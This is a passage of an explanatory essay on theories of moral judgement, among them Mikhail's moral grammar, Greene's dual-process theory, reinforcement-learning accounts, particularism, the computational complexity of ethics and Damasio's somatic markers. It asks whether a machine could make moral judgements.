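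The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people are responding to the structure of the act. His *Universal moral grammar* (2007) borrows its concepts and models from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule it breaks, because their minds assign it a structure that nobody has pointed out to them. Mikhail thinks that we do something similar with acts. Simplified, the procedure runs like this:

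1. Put the events in causal order, starting from the agent's bodily movement.
2. Mark the good effects and the bad ones.
3. Assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that the agent is aiming at the good effect.
4. Trace the causal chain back from that goal to the movement. Whatever lies on the chain is a means.
5. Count any other foreseen effect as a side effect.
6. Apply the rules. Killing or assaulting someone as a means is forbidden. Harm as a side effect is permissible if the good outweighs it and there was no less harmful way to achieve the good.

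In the switch case, you throw the switch, the trolley turns, and the five survive. The death of the man on the side track is not part of this causal chain, because the five would have survived even if the side track had been empty. In the footbridge case, you push the man, he stops the trolley, and the five survive. Without the man, nobody would be saved, so he is part of the chain and the rule against harming people as a means applies.

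Mikhail treats the push itself as a battery (the lawyers' term for touching someone harmfully without consent), and the push is certainly a means of stopping the trolley. This is his answer to the objection that, strictly, the man's body stops the trolley and his death is only a side effect. A computer could carry out this procedure once it had the causal facts and a list of what counts as bad. The procedure depends only on form, like the inference from "he made a promise and he stayed to help".

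Pushing someone also involves physical contact, unlike throwing a switch, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of using someone as a means. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes a third case, in which you throw a switch that opens a trapdoor under the large man. He is still the means of stopping the trolley, but you never touch him. People judge this worse than diverting the trolley onto a man on a side track but much more acceptable than pushing the large man, so evidently both physical contact and using someone as a means affect their judgement.

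People's difficulty in justifying their verdicts gives some support to the comparison with grammar. In another study by Cushman and colleagues, 68% of people whose verdicts followed the distinction between means and side effects failed to give an adequate reason for them. Only 19% failed when the distinction was between doing harm and allowing it. People seem to apply the rule about means without knowing what it is, much as they apply rules of syntax.

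But *A Linguistic Analogy* points out that the order in which people hear cases sometimes affects their verdicts, even if they are professional philosophers. That shouldn't happen if people simply read off the structure of each case and apply fixed rules. Mikhail's supporters can reply, as linguists do, that people can know a rule and still make mistakes in using it. That's fair, but the more verdicts they explain as mistakes, the less any particular set of verdicts can count for or against the theory. Crockett objects instead that the theory explains how the mind identifies means and side effects in a story, but not how it assigns values to them or combines those values into a verdict.

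### Verdicts first, reasons afterwards

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which a quick intuition usually causes a moral judgement and people then look for reasons to defend it. His most famous evidence comes from interviews about stories of disgusting but apparently harmless acts, such as a brother and sister sleeping together. Many participants insisted that the acts were wrong but admitted that they couldn't explain why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

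Dumbfounding is less common than its fame suggests. In replications that Malle reanalysed, 32% of those who called an act wrong gave at least one dumbfounded response. That is surprisingly few, given that the interviewer's job in Haidt's procedure was to undermine any reason they offered. The researchers also refused to count "because it's incest" as a reason, although naming the broken norm seems a good way to start. Many participants in later studies did not believe that the act was harmless.

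Even if Haidt is right that people often just see that something is wrong, their intuition has to respond to something. A person who recoils from pushing the man but not from throwing the switch has told the two acts apart. Malle argues that if an intuition is the first sense of good or bad, which arises within 300 to 600 milliseconds, it comes too early to take account of anyone's reasons for acting. If it is a full judgement of blame, it has already used the information about intentions and excuses that reasoning was supposed to supply. The speed of a moral judgement is therefore poor evidence that it involved little processing.

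Haidt's choice of stories may also have made judgement look more intuitive than it is. As Guglielmo notes, the characters always act deliberately and without an excuse, so the only question is whether the act breaks a norm, and people can usually answer that straight away. In the trolley cases, everybody agrees that killing is bad, but people have to think harder about whether saving five people justifies it.

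### Feeling against calculation

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene drew on both kinds of case for his dual-process theory. According to the theory, a fast emotional response makes people reject harming someone at close quarters, while slower, controlled reasoning favours whatever saves the most lives. In the switch case the emotion is weak, so the reasoning prevails. Pushing a man to his death arouses a stronger emotion, which usually overrides the reasoning. Researchers call approval of the sacrifice a utilitarian response, assuming that people approve because the sacrifice produces the better total outcome. They call refusal a deontological response, after the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences.

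In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas of both sorts. "Personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case produced more activity in regions then associated with emotion, and "impersonal" ones like the switch case produced more in regions associated with working memory. People who approved of the personal harms also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome something. In a later experiment, participants read dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed utilitarian responses but not deontological ones. The theory could also explain why people approve of pushing more often if they have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the frontal lobes that helps link situations to emotions.

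Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that almost none of this evidence supports two processes. Their main objection is to inferring how a person reasoned from her answer. This is legitimate only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always favours the same answer, and people never make mistakes in using either. If half the participants would divert the trolley and half would not, researchers would report that half reasoned as utilitarians and half as deontologists, but they would have got the same result if everybody had tossed a coin or used one unreliable method. Studies that start by labelling the answers "utilitarian" and "deontological" therefore cannot test whether the labels are right.

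The brain scans don't show whether someone is feeling or calculating, because the regions involved do many things. The 2001 scans also compared brain activity between kinds of dilemma, rather than between people who approved and people who refused.

Later work has also weakened the behavioural evidence. Other researchers reanalysed the response times and found that the slow approvals depended on a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the harm. In another experiment, people gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. If reasoning has to overrule emotion, many of them should have refused at first and then changed their minds. They did so in only about 11% of the pairs of answers, and in about 74% they approved of the sacrifice both times. In a study of more than 1,400 people, neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often participants gave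 utilitarian responses.

Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process theory, which Cohen helped to develop. In this theory, people compare how much they value the two options, gradually gathering evidence until it clearly favours one, so close comparisons take longer and produce more mistakes. They explain reluctance to push the man as a bias towards doing nothing, which people have because killing the wrong person would be such a serious error. They report that the model accounts for over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times.

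Defenders of the dual-process theory have some good answers. They don't need to assume that reasoning is infallible. If utilitarian reasoning led to approval only four times out of five, approval would still be evidence of it, and experiments would merely need more participants. The labels are not arbitrary either, since Paul Conway and colleagues found in 2018 that professional philosophers' trolley verdicts reflect the division between consequentialists and deontologists. However, when another team showed a standard set of dilemmas to five philosophers, the philosophers thought that fewer than half offered a choice between utilitarian and deontological options. Defenders can also ask why people are much more biased towards doing nothing when they would have to push somebody than when they would have to throw a switch. If the answer is that pushing people is horrible, the bias reflects the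 emotional response that the theory describes.

Quinlan and Cohen also call the theory unfalsifiable, but they list results that they say contradict it. It would be fairer to say that Greene's early theory made predictions, several of which failed, and that the theory has since become less specific. Greene has given up the original criteria for sorting dilemmas into personal and impersonal. The idea that slow reasoning corrects fast emotion has held up worst, but the evidence is still reasonably consistent with the more modest idea that a verdict reflects several considerations, not all of them about the number of deaths.

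### Learning that pushing people is bad

Cushman (2013) proposes that one process attaches value to outcomes and another attaches it directly to actions. He thinks "emotion versus cognition" is the wrong contrast, because both processes involve both. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move anyone to act, so the process that leads people to favour saving the five must also involve caring about the outcome. The process that makes people recoil from pushing must involve cognition, because it has to detect that the case involves pushing.

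He takes this distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from reward and punishment. A model-free program keeps a running value, *Q*, for each action in each kind of situation. After every attempt it adjusts that value by a simple rule:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, or the punishment if the number is negative. The difference *r* − *Q* is the prediction error, meaning how much better or worse things went than expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single experience shifts the value. (Fuller versions also count the value of the situation to which the action leads.)

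A small child might start by giving pushing a value of 0. Each time she pushes another child, that child cries and an adult scolds her, which we can count as −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value changes as follows.

| Push | *Q* before | Prediction error | *Q* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| 2nd | −2 | −8 | −3.6 |
| 3rd | −3.6 | −6.4 | −4.88 |
| 10th | −8.66 | −1.34 | −8.93 |

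Years later she is standing on the footbridge. Pushing a person has a value of −8.93 and standing still has a value of 0, so the calculation favours standing still. It doesn't include the five workers. The value of pushing summarises how pushing turned out in the past, but doesn't record why it turned out badly. If she pushed the man and got a reward of +10 for saving the workers, the value would rise only to −5.14. It would rise above zero only after the third such rescue.

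A model-based program instead uses a model of what leads to what to predict the outcome of each action, then compares those outcomes. If each death counts as −10, pushing the man comes to −10 and standing still comes to −50, so the program pushes. If the story changes so that the trolley is empty and the track is clear, it stops pushing at once, whereas the model-free value is the same in both stories. This kind of planning is more flexible but takes far more computation, because the possibilities multiply with every step ahead. Kool et al. (2018) describe research that treats the competition between habit and planning as a trade-off between the benefits of each and the computation it requires.

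Few adults have pushed anyone to their death, so it isn't obvious where the negative value would come from. Crockett suggests that children learn it by hitting and shoving, by watching others do so, and by hearing from adults what will happen if they hit or shove. People can also imagine an action and its results, and update the stored value as though they had tried it. Planning could then retrain habit, so our aversions could change.

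Crockett adds a third system, which she calls Pavlovian, that makes people automatically shrink from anything unpleasant. She thinks it also affects planning, because people tend to stop following a line of thought when it leads to a horrible outcome. She uses this to explain why people judge harm used as a means differently from harm that is a side effect. Suppose saving five lives is worth +5 and one death is worth −1. Someone who thinks everything through gets +4 for both the side track and the trapdoor. Someone who stops thinking at the man's death gets different results. In the side track case, his death is on a separate branch from the rescue, so ignoring it leaves +5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after his death on the same branch, so it is ignored too, which leaves 0.

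Crockett and Mikhail therefore rely on the same structure but interpret it differently. Mikhail thinks people who distinguish means from side effects are following a rule. Crockett thinks they may instead be avoiding an unpleasant thought, and that someone who could bear to think the case through might see less difference. Her account also fills the gap she found in his by adding up the values from the three systems and turning the totals into probabilities, so the better-rated action is more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. That makes her account easier to defend than a theory in which each kind of reasoning always produces its own answer.

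There is some direct evidence that people attach value to actions themselves. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, although they knew nobody would get hurt. The effect was stronger when they performed the actions than when they watched someone else do so. Watching had no more effect than harmless movements did, which suggests that the participants weren't just picturing an injury.

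Cushman also describes a study in which people rated how much various things would upset them, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a stage knife or seeing a footballer break his leg. Those who most disliked actions like the stabbing, which did no harm, were more likely to condemn the sacrifice in trolley cases, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Dislike of harmful outcomes, like the broken leg, predicted little or nothing.

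More recent work looks at the learning itself. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming someone else than when protecting themselves. How much they did so varied with their moral judgements. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) reports four experiments on the idea that people also learn from results whether to trust rules or cost-benefit reasoning. Someone who got bad results from following moral rules would then start to weigh costs and benefits instead.

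Quinlan and Cohen extend their criticism to Cushman's theory because it doesn't specify when each system becomes active, what it will produce or how the two interact. The example above supports their criticism. The −8.93 and the −50 are on compatible scales only because I chose the numbers, and which system prevails depends on how much weight each receives. The equations are exact, but predicting a particular person's verdict requires estimating the numbers first.

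### From a value to a verdict

Ayars (2016) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that people learn to dislike many actions they don't consider wrong. Someone who has burnt her hand on a stove acquires a negative value for touching stoves by the same rule, but doesn't conclude that touching them is immoral. Similarly, an actor may hate having to use the stage knife without thinking that he wrongs anyone. Ayars also finds little evidence for the theory's central prediction that, other things being equal, people with different histories of reward and punishment will reach different moral verdicts.

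Something must therefore turn an aversion into a verdict, and Malle suggests that it is comparison with a norm. Breaking your own leg is bad, but breaking someone else's violates a norm against injuring people, and that is why we call it wrong. A computer could store a list of norms and compare acts with it. But breaking a norm, such as a dress code, isn't necessarily immoral. Calling an act wrong doesn't necessarily mean judging it immoral either. In one study that Guglielmo cites, 45% of people said there was something wrong with couples French kissing in public, and presumably many of them meant only that it was bad manners.

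Psychologists who ask participants whether an act is morally wrong usually rely on them to know what "wrong" means. Their theories explain much about the answers, including why people approve less of pushing someone into a trolley's path than of diverting the trolley, why they blame others for unlucky outcomes, and why they can reach a verdict in less than two seconds. A program that combined Mikhail's procedure with a set of learned values might give most of the same answers, including "wrong" for the footbridge case. But the participants already understood the word, and none of these theories explains what that understanding consists of.

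## Whether weighing moral considerations can be computed

The friend in the restaurant had to weigh a promise against a stranger's need. According to a Scientific American article on ethics for robots, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought of such weighing as "moral arithmetic". Ross, by contrast, thought we can only study a case until we form an opinion about which duty is more pressing, and that it is never more than an opinion. Some later philosophers have concluded that no procedure could weigh duties for us. Since computers only follow procedures, that would seem to rule them out as moral judges.

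### Deciding and choosing

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's own words into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In 1976 he published a book against confusing judgement with calculation. *The Limits of Computation* traces his concern partly to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written that government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

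Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains Joseph Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program. Choosing depends on judgement, which can take account of emotions and other non-numerical factors, and can compare apples with oranges without first converting both into a common unit.

But computers don't need a common unit either. A program could follow the rule "help anyone in danger first, then keep your promises, then please yourself" without measuring anything. That rule is crude, but a program could also learn from examples which of two things people prefer in given circumstances, without anyone assigning a number to either. So Weizenbaum's contrast counts against one way a computer could weigh things but doesn't rule out others.

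He also argued that computers "ought not be given such tasks" as making judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He allowed that they can do so, and may get some of them right, but held that they would always reach their decisions on grounds that no human being should accept. He had warned earlier that when a machine produces a judgement, no human is responsible for it and nobody has any basis for challenging it. These may be good reasons to keep computers out of the courts, but they don't show that computers are unable to judge, just as a judge who ought not to try her own brother may still be able to.

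### Cases that break the rules

One argument that the grounds of a computer's decision are bound to be inadequate comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that nobody can reduce a mature moral outlook to a set of rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) quotes his main reason, which is that however subtle the rules, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

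Trying to state a rule shows what he means. "Keep your promises" gives the wrong answer at the roadside. "Keep your promises unless someone needs urgent help" gives the wrong answer if an ambulance crew is already there and the man would only be in the way. If we added an exception for that, he would have to leave even if the injured person were his daughter and she was asking for him. Exceptions to moral principles are common, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* observes that exceptions to the exceptions are not unusual.

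Jonathan Dancy's theory of why this happens is that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be "no reason at all in another ..." (quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral particularism*). This is holism about reasons, which Dancy uses to support particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of principles.

### A promise obtained by fraud

Suppose a man promises £50 to someone collecting for flood victims. Normally, his promise is a reason to pay. But if the collector is a swindler who invented the flood, the promise may count against paying, because keeping it would reward the fraud. If we assume for simplicity that the swindler's lies make no difference to a man who promised nothing, we can score the case for paying as follows.

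| Promise? | Fraud? | Score for paying |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | +1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 |

A program that adds up a fixed weight for each feature cannot produce these scores. The second row requires a weight of +1 for the promise, and the third requires a weight of 0 for the fraud, so the last row would come to +1. Giving fraud a weight of −2 would correct the last row but make the third wrong.

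The program needs one more term, which applies only when both features are present. If *p* is 1 when there is a promise and 0 otherwise, and *f* does the same for fraud, then

score = *p* − 2*pf*

gives all four scores. A neural network can do this with an extra node that becomes active only when both features are present and that lowers the score by 2. Anyone who thinks that fraud merely cancels a promise, without turning it into a reason against, can use −1 instead of −2. So if Dancy is right about reasons, simple weighting fails, but computation does not.

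Another solution is to keep the addition and change the features. If an honestly obtained promise scores +1 and a fraudulently obtained one scores −1, the weights add up again. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, similarly objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. The ultimate reason for paying may be that it keeps faith with people who have dealt honestly with you, which always counts in favour. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Dancy distinguishes reasons from the conditions that enable, disable, strengthen or weaken them, but Hooker argues that this distinction, even if it exists, doesn't entail particularism.

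### Exceptions without end

The extra term works only because somebody had already thought of fraud. A promise may also lose its force if the man made it at gunpoint, in a fever or as a joke, or if the other person has since released him from it. And deception doesn't always defeat a promise. If a woman's friends trick her into promising to be home by eight because they have planned a surprise party, she still has some reason to be home by then. If the list of such conditions is endless, no program can contain it.

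A finite program can deal with an endless list, though, if the items have something in common. For example, it can tell whether any number is even by checking the last digit, without a list of all the even numbers. Perhaps promises made under threat, in a fever or because of fraud all fail to bind for the same reason, which is that the person did not freely and knowingly commit himself. A particularist will reply that this principle has exceptions too, as the surprise party suggests, and that deciding what counts as "freely" takes moral judgement. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues similarly that following the laws of war would demand a great deal of a machine, because the rules are of many kinds, the meanings of their terms vary, and applying them requires reasoning that can draw on anything the machine knows.

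But people manage this somehow. The friend has a finite brain and learned about promises from a limited number of cases, yet she can usually tell whether an excuse that nobody has used before is a good one. She can't be consulting an infinite list. If the simulation argument is sound, a program could do whatever she is doing, even if neither she nor the programmer could state a principle that covers it.

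### Principles and programs

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the failure of moral codes to argue against autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better technology could never overcome. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out their argument in steps, which apply to machines in general:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
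2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

They mainly argue that moral judgement cannot be codified. Besides McDowell and Dancy, they cite philosophers who accept moral principles but think that nobody can apply them without already having moral judgement. To connect codifiability with machines, they rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence. He argued that a computer needs a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. They accept that they might be mistaken, but insist that their argument, if correct, applies to all future machines.

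The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "codifiable". It might mean that someone could state and apply a finite set of principles that give the right verdicts. McDowell gives good reason to doubt that morality is codifiable in this sense, but a machine could do without such principles if some program gave the right verdicts. "Codifiable" might also mean just that such a program exists, which McDowell's argument doesn't rule out.

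Nobody can state a rule that separates every handwritten 1 from every handwritten 7, yet neural networks tell them apart very well. The programmer's instructions cover how to multiply, add and adjust connections after a mistake, but not what a 7 looks like. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, pointing out that a machine could derive its own principles from many sample cases or emulate a human brain.

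Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Opponents of particularism use this to argue that there must be some exceptionless moral principles. If the man was right to miss lunch, then any act exactly like his in every non-moral respect is right too. This principle is true but useless, since no other act will be exactly like his. Still, it bears on whether any program could give the right verdicts, because it suggests that the facts of a case settle the verdict, even if nobody can state how.

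Turing proved that no program can always tell which programs eventually stop, by showing that every candidate fails in some case. McDowell has no comparable proof about moral verdicts. His evidence is that people keep finding counterexamples to the moral codes they write down, but all of those codes have had far fewer terms than the billions of adjustable connections in a large language model.

### Learning from cases

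Particularists think people learn to judge from particular cases, so a machine that learns the same way might seem ideal to them. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) suggests that a model trained on a much wider range of circumstances than any person encounters in a lifetime could partly overcome the narrowness of individual experience. But it warns that the model might absorb the biases in its cases.

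Critics made a similar complaint about Delphi, a program that learned from many people's verdicts to judge acts described in a sentence or so. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) quotes their objection that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority view and "is not inherently correct". That's true, but people who grow up among bigots also learn from a biased sample, and they still make moral judgements.

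Holism does make learning harder, and the theory of machine learning gives some idea of how much. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, presents a standard formula for the number of examples, *n*, that a learner needs:

*n* = (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ)

Here |*H*| is the number of possible rules the learner is choosing between, ε is the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding that rate. The formula assumes that the correct rule is one of these |*H*| rules and that the examples are a random sample with correct verdicts.

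Suppose 30 yes-or-no features describe every case, and we accept a 5% error rate on new cases and a 5% chance of exceeding it. The number of examples needed for learning then depends greatly on how the features can interact.

| What the learner assumes | Possible rules | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a fixed whole-number weight from −2 to 2 | 5³⁰ | about 1,000 |
| Each pair of features can also have such a weight | 5⁴⁶⁵ | about 15,000 |
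| Any combination can matter in any way | 2 to the power of 2³⁰ | about 15 billion |

The promise and the fraud interact as a pair, and learning how such pairs interact takes about 15 times as many examples as simple weighting would, which is manageable. But if any combination can matter in any way, the learner needs more examples than the roughly one billion possible cases, so it would more or less have to memorise the answers. Nobody could learn morality that way. Since children do learn it, either most combinations don't matter or children start out with some idea of which ones do.

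Particularists face a version of this problem too. If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, the colour of a man's shoelaces seems to have the same standing as his promises. Some particularists therefore say that promises are reasons by default and shoelaces aren't. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or don't solve the problem. But a learner needs some such distinction. Stenseke explains that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable pattern in the data, so each method succeeds only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others.

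Stenseke thinks the real difficulty for moral machine learning is justifying such assumptions. He quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that whoever builds a learning machine has to decide beforehand which things count as similar. He wonders whether such a machine could have a genuine moral insight, since it would only filter its data through its makers' assumptions. But the same doubt applies to people, because evolution and upbringing largely determine what strikes them as similar. Stenseke also warns against reading too much into the theory, since neural networks often generalise far better than it can explain.

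### When values conflict

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) gives another reason why morality might be hard to learn. Most truths are connected, so you can infer some from others. Anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris. A language model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in its training data and to detect falsehoods, which fit badly with everything else. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given this as a reason for optimism about AI.

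Queloz doubts that moral truths cohere in this way. He draws on value pluralism, which holds that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed order of priority resolves the conflicts. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one of them is false. But the man at the roadside can be right that he ought to meet his friend and right that he ought to help the stranger, even though he can't do both. If he helps the stranger, the promise still gives him reason to regret the missed lunch and to apologise. So a model can infer fewer moral truths from the ones it already has.

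This would make moral truth harder to learn, as Queloz says, but not impossible. Pluralists can accept that some moral truths are connected. If it is wrong to miss a lunch out of laziness, it is presumably wrong to miss a dinner for the same reason. People also have to learn about values from incomplete and conflicting examples, and they seem to cope.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that the problem comes from the design of present AI systems, which it considers insensitive to such connections in every field, not just ethics. If so, a different design might solve the problem, and we could conclude little from Queloz's argument about what a computer could do in principle.

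Queloz also argues that some judgements cannot be delegated. He discusses Kaleido, a program that takes a description such as "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", generates a hundred considerations that might bear on it, keeps some of them, and scores their relevance. The scores reflect how likely GPT-4, the language model that produced the training data, was to mention each consideration. A better program might predict what its user would consider relevant, but Queloz says the user would still have to judge what is most important to her in this situation and whether to act on the program's advice. If she is choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting, and neither is better overall, she can't settle the matter by collecting more information.

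That seems right, but her mother couldn't make the choice for her either. The argument is about making one's own decisions. Queloz accepts that other people can answer the impersonal question of what someone should do given all the relevant considerations. The friend in the restaurant is judging what somebody else did, and this argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't do the same.

### Too many possibilities

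Even if a program for moral judgement exists, it might take too long to run. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. Choosing every ingredient you like is quick, but you may get sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. Two ingredients, like a promise and a fraud, can have a value together that differs from the sum of their separate values. To be sure of the best salad, you would have to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one a second, and each further ingredient doubles the time.

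Many moral problems have this structure. Suppose a rescue team has to visit 20 flooded houses, and the order affects who survives. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and a computer checking a billion of them each second would take about 77 years. Better methods can rule out many possibilities without checking them, but Stenseke surveys dozens of results showing that the problems posed by the main ethical theories are mostly intractable, meaning that in the worst case the time needed to solve them grows extremely quickly with their size. Often even finding a good approximation is intractable. If an agent has only partial information and must plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm can always find the best plan, however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

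Morally perfect people are impossible for the same reason, unless human brains can do what no computer can. Stenseke proposes that limits on computation also constrain human morality, and that if a moral theory requires more computation than anyone can carry out, this may be a reason to revise it. His results show that neither computers nor people can always find the best thing to do, but they don't show that a computer cannot make moral judgements.

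How much this matters to an ordinary verdict depends on what "right" means. For a strict utilitarian, the man did right only if no other act open to him would have turned out better, so judging even one act means comparing it with every alternative. Although Bentham's arithmetic is simple to describe, it is almost impossible to finish. For Ross, the friend needs only to notice the relevant duties and decide which is more pressing.

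Simple rules save time, but Stenseke points out that anyone who relies on them assumes that what worked before will work again. An agent can check whether a rule still works by thinking the case through, but that takes the time the rule was meant to save. Stenseke doubts that people use exhaustive searches in everyday moral life, and suggests that they may rely on resources his analysis leaves out, including emotions, guilt and shame.

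## How bodily feeling is supposed to guide choice

Feelings could shorten such searches. Someone who can't stand ten of the thirty ingredients at Stenseke's salad bar could check every combination of the rest in 12 days instead of 34 years. The neurologist Antonio Damasio (1994), in *Descartes' Error*, argues that emotions narrow our practical choices in much this way, and that people who lose them choose badly however intelligent they are. Meeting very unemotional patients whose lives were in ruins led him to doubt the common belief, which he had grown up with, that sound decisions come from a cool head.

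### Gage and Elliot

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. He survived and his intelligence seemed unharmed, but on Antonio Damasio's account he could no longer keep a job, took foolish financial risks and fell out with his family. Hanna Damasio and colleagues reconstructed the rod's path and concluded that it had destroyed part of the frontal lobes centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

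Gage's case is weak evidence because nobody measured his intelligence or his emotions. In their critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) note that Malcolm Macmillan has challenged Damasio's version of the case. Gage later drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, which would be surprising if he couldn't plan.

Damasio could examine a modern patient, whom he calls Elliot, much more thoroughly. Elliot had lost the vmPFC on both sides to a brain tumour. Afterwards he chose unsuitable friends and business partners, could not plan ahead, and lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Yet his memory, attention and reasoning were normal or better. Given an awkward social situation, he could list many ways to handle it and what each would lead to, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He described his own disasters as if they had happened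 to somebody else. After looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, he said such things would once have moved him but no longer did.

Other patients with similar damage showed the same lack of reaction. When people respond emotionally they sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes experiments that used this to compare vmPFC patients with healthy people and with people who had brain damage elsewhere. All three groups reacted to a loud noise, but only the vmPFC patients failed to react to pictures of mutilated bodies and social catastrophes.

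Damasio reasoned largely by elimination. The patients had the knowledge, intelligence, language, memory and attention that good decisions need, but their emotions were abnormal, so he inferred that the loss of emotion helped cause their bad decisions. This is a reasonable guess, but the same injury could have caused the loss of emotion and the bad decisions independently.

### What Descartes thought about the passions

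Damasio quotes Descartes' claim that the soul is entirely distinct from the body and would still be what it is without a body. In a passage reproduced in *Antonio Damasio on Emotion and Reason* (2011), he calls this "the abyssal separation between body and mind". He thinks Descartes was wrong to separate reasoning, suffering and moral judgement, among other things, from the body.

In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes argued that the passions are useful in practical life because they dispose us to want what nature tells us is good for us, and to go on wanting it. Fear, for example, disposes us to run away. He concluded that the passions are all good by nature, and that we need only avoid misusing them or having them to excess. He did warn that they exaggerate how good or bad things are, so we should check them against experience and reason. Many readers have nonetheless taken the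 error in Damasio's title to be a low opinion of emotion. *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error*, a review of the book in Psychiatric Times, says that for a follower of Descartes, reasoning at its best is pure and dispassionate.

Descartes even described something like Damasio's own mechanism. Some people cannot bear the smell of roses or the presence of a cat, and he suggested that a rose had given them a headache, or a cat had frightened them, in the cradle. He thought they had forgotten the event, but the aversion stayed imprinted on the brain for life.

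So Damasio is right that Descartes thought a mind could exist and reason without a body, but Descartes didn't think that people could live well without passions. Elliot's case doesn't refute the claim about the soul, because Descartes could have answered that a soul joined to a body depends on the brain for its passions and loses them when the brain is damaged.

### From an old experience to a new choice

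In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of a bodily state. Take away the tense muscles, the tight stomach and the racing heart, he thought, and no anger remains. Damasio extends this idea from emotions to decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis is that past experience attaches bodily feelings to options, and that these feelings, or the brain's simulations of them, then bias our choices. ("Somatic" just means bodily.)

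Suppose a man once went into business with a charming acquaintance who cheated him, and he felt sick for weeks afterwards. Years later, another charming acquaintance suggests a partnership. On Damasio's theory, he decides as follows.

1. The original experience pairs a kind of situation with a bodily state, in this case charming partners with nausea.
2. His vmPFC stores the link between them. It doesn't store the facts, which other parts of the brain hold, or the nausea, which the body can produce again when needed.
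3. The new proposal brings back the relevant facts. At almost the same moment, the vmPFC sets off the old emotional response.
4. This can happen through the "body loop", in which his stomach really does tighten and the brain registers the change. It can also happen through the "as-if loop", in which the vmPFC makes the brain's body-sensing regions behave as if his stomach had tightened, bypassing the stomach.
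5. The bodily pattern occurs together with the thought of the partnership and marks it as bad. If he notices the feeling, it works as an alarm. If he doesn't, it can still bias his thinking.
6. He drops the partnership, or at least hesitates over it, and compares the costs and benefits of his remaining options in the ordinary way.
7. He chooses.

Damasio thinks the body loop came first in evolution, and that people may now use the as-if loop more often. If so, a decision-maker might not need much of a body, which matters for machines. He also thinks markers strengthen attention and working memory, so a person can keep the important prospects in mind long enough to reason about them.

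According to Damasio, the body plays a part in decisions such as choosing a business partner because personal and social decisions have often brought us pleasure or pain, and the brain registers both as states of the body. He suspects that evolution adapted a mechanism for avoiding physical dangers to deal with more complicated ones.

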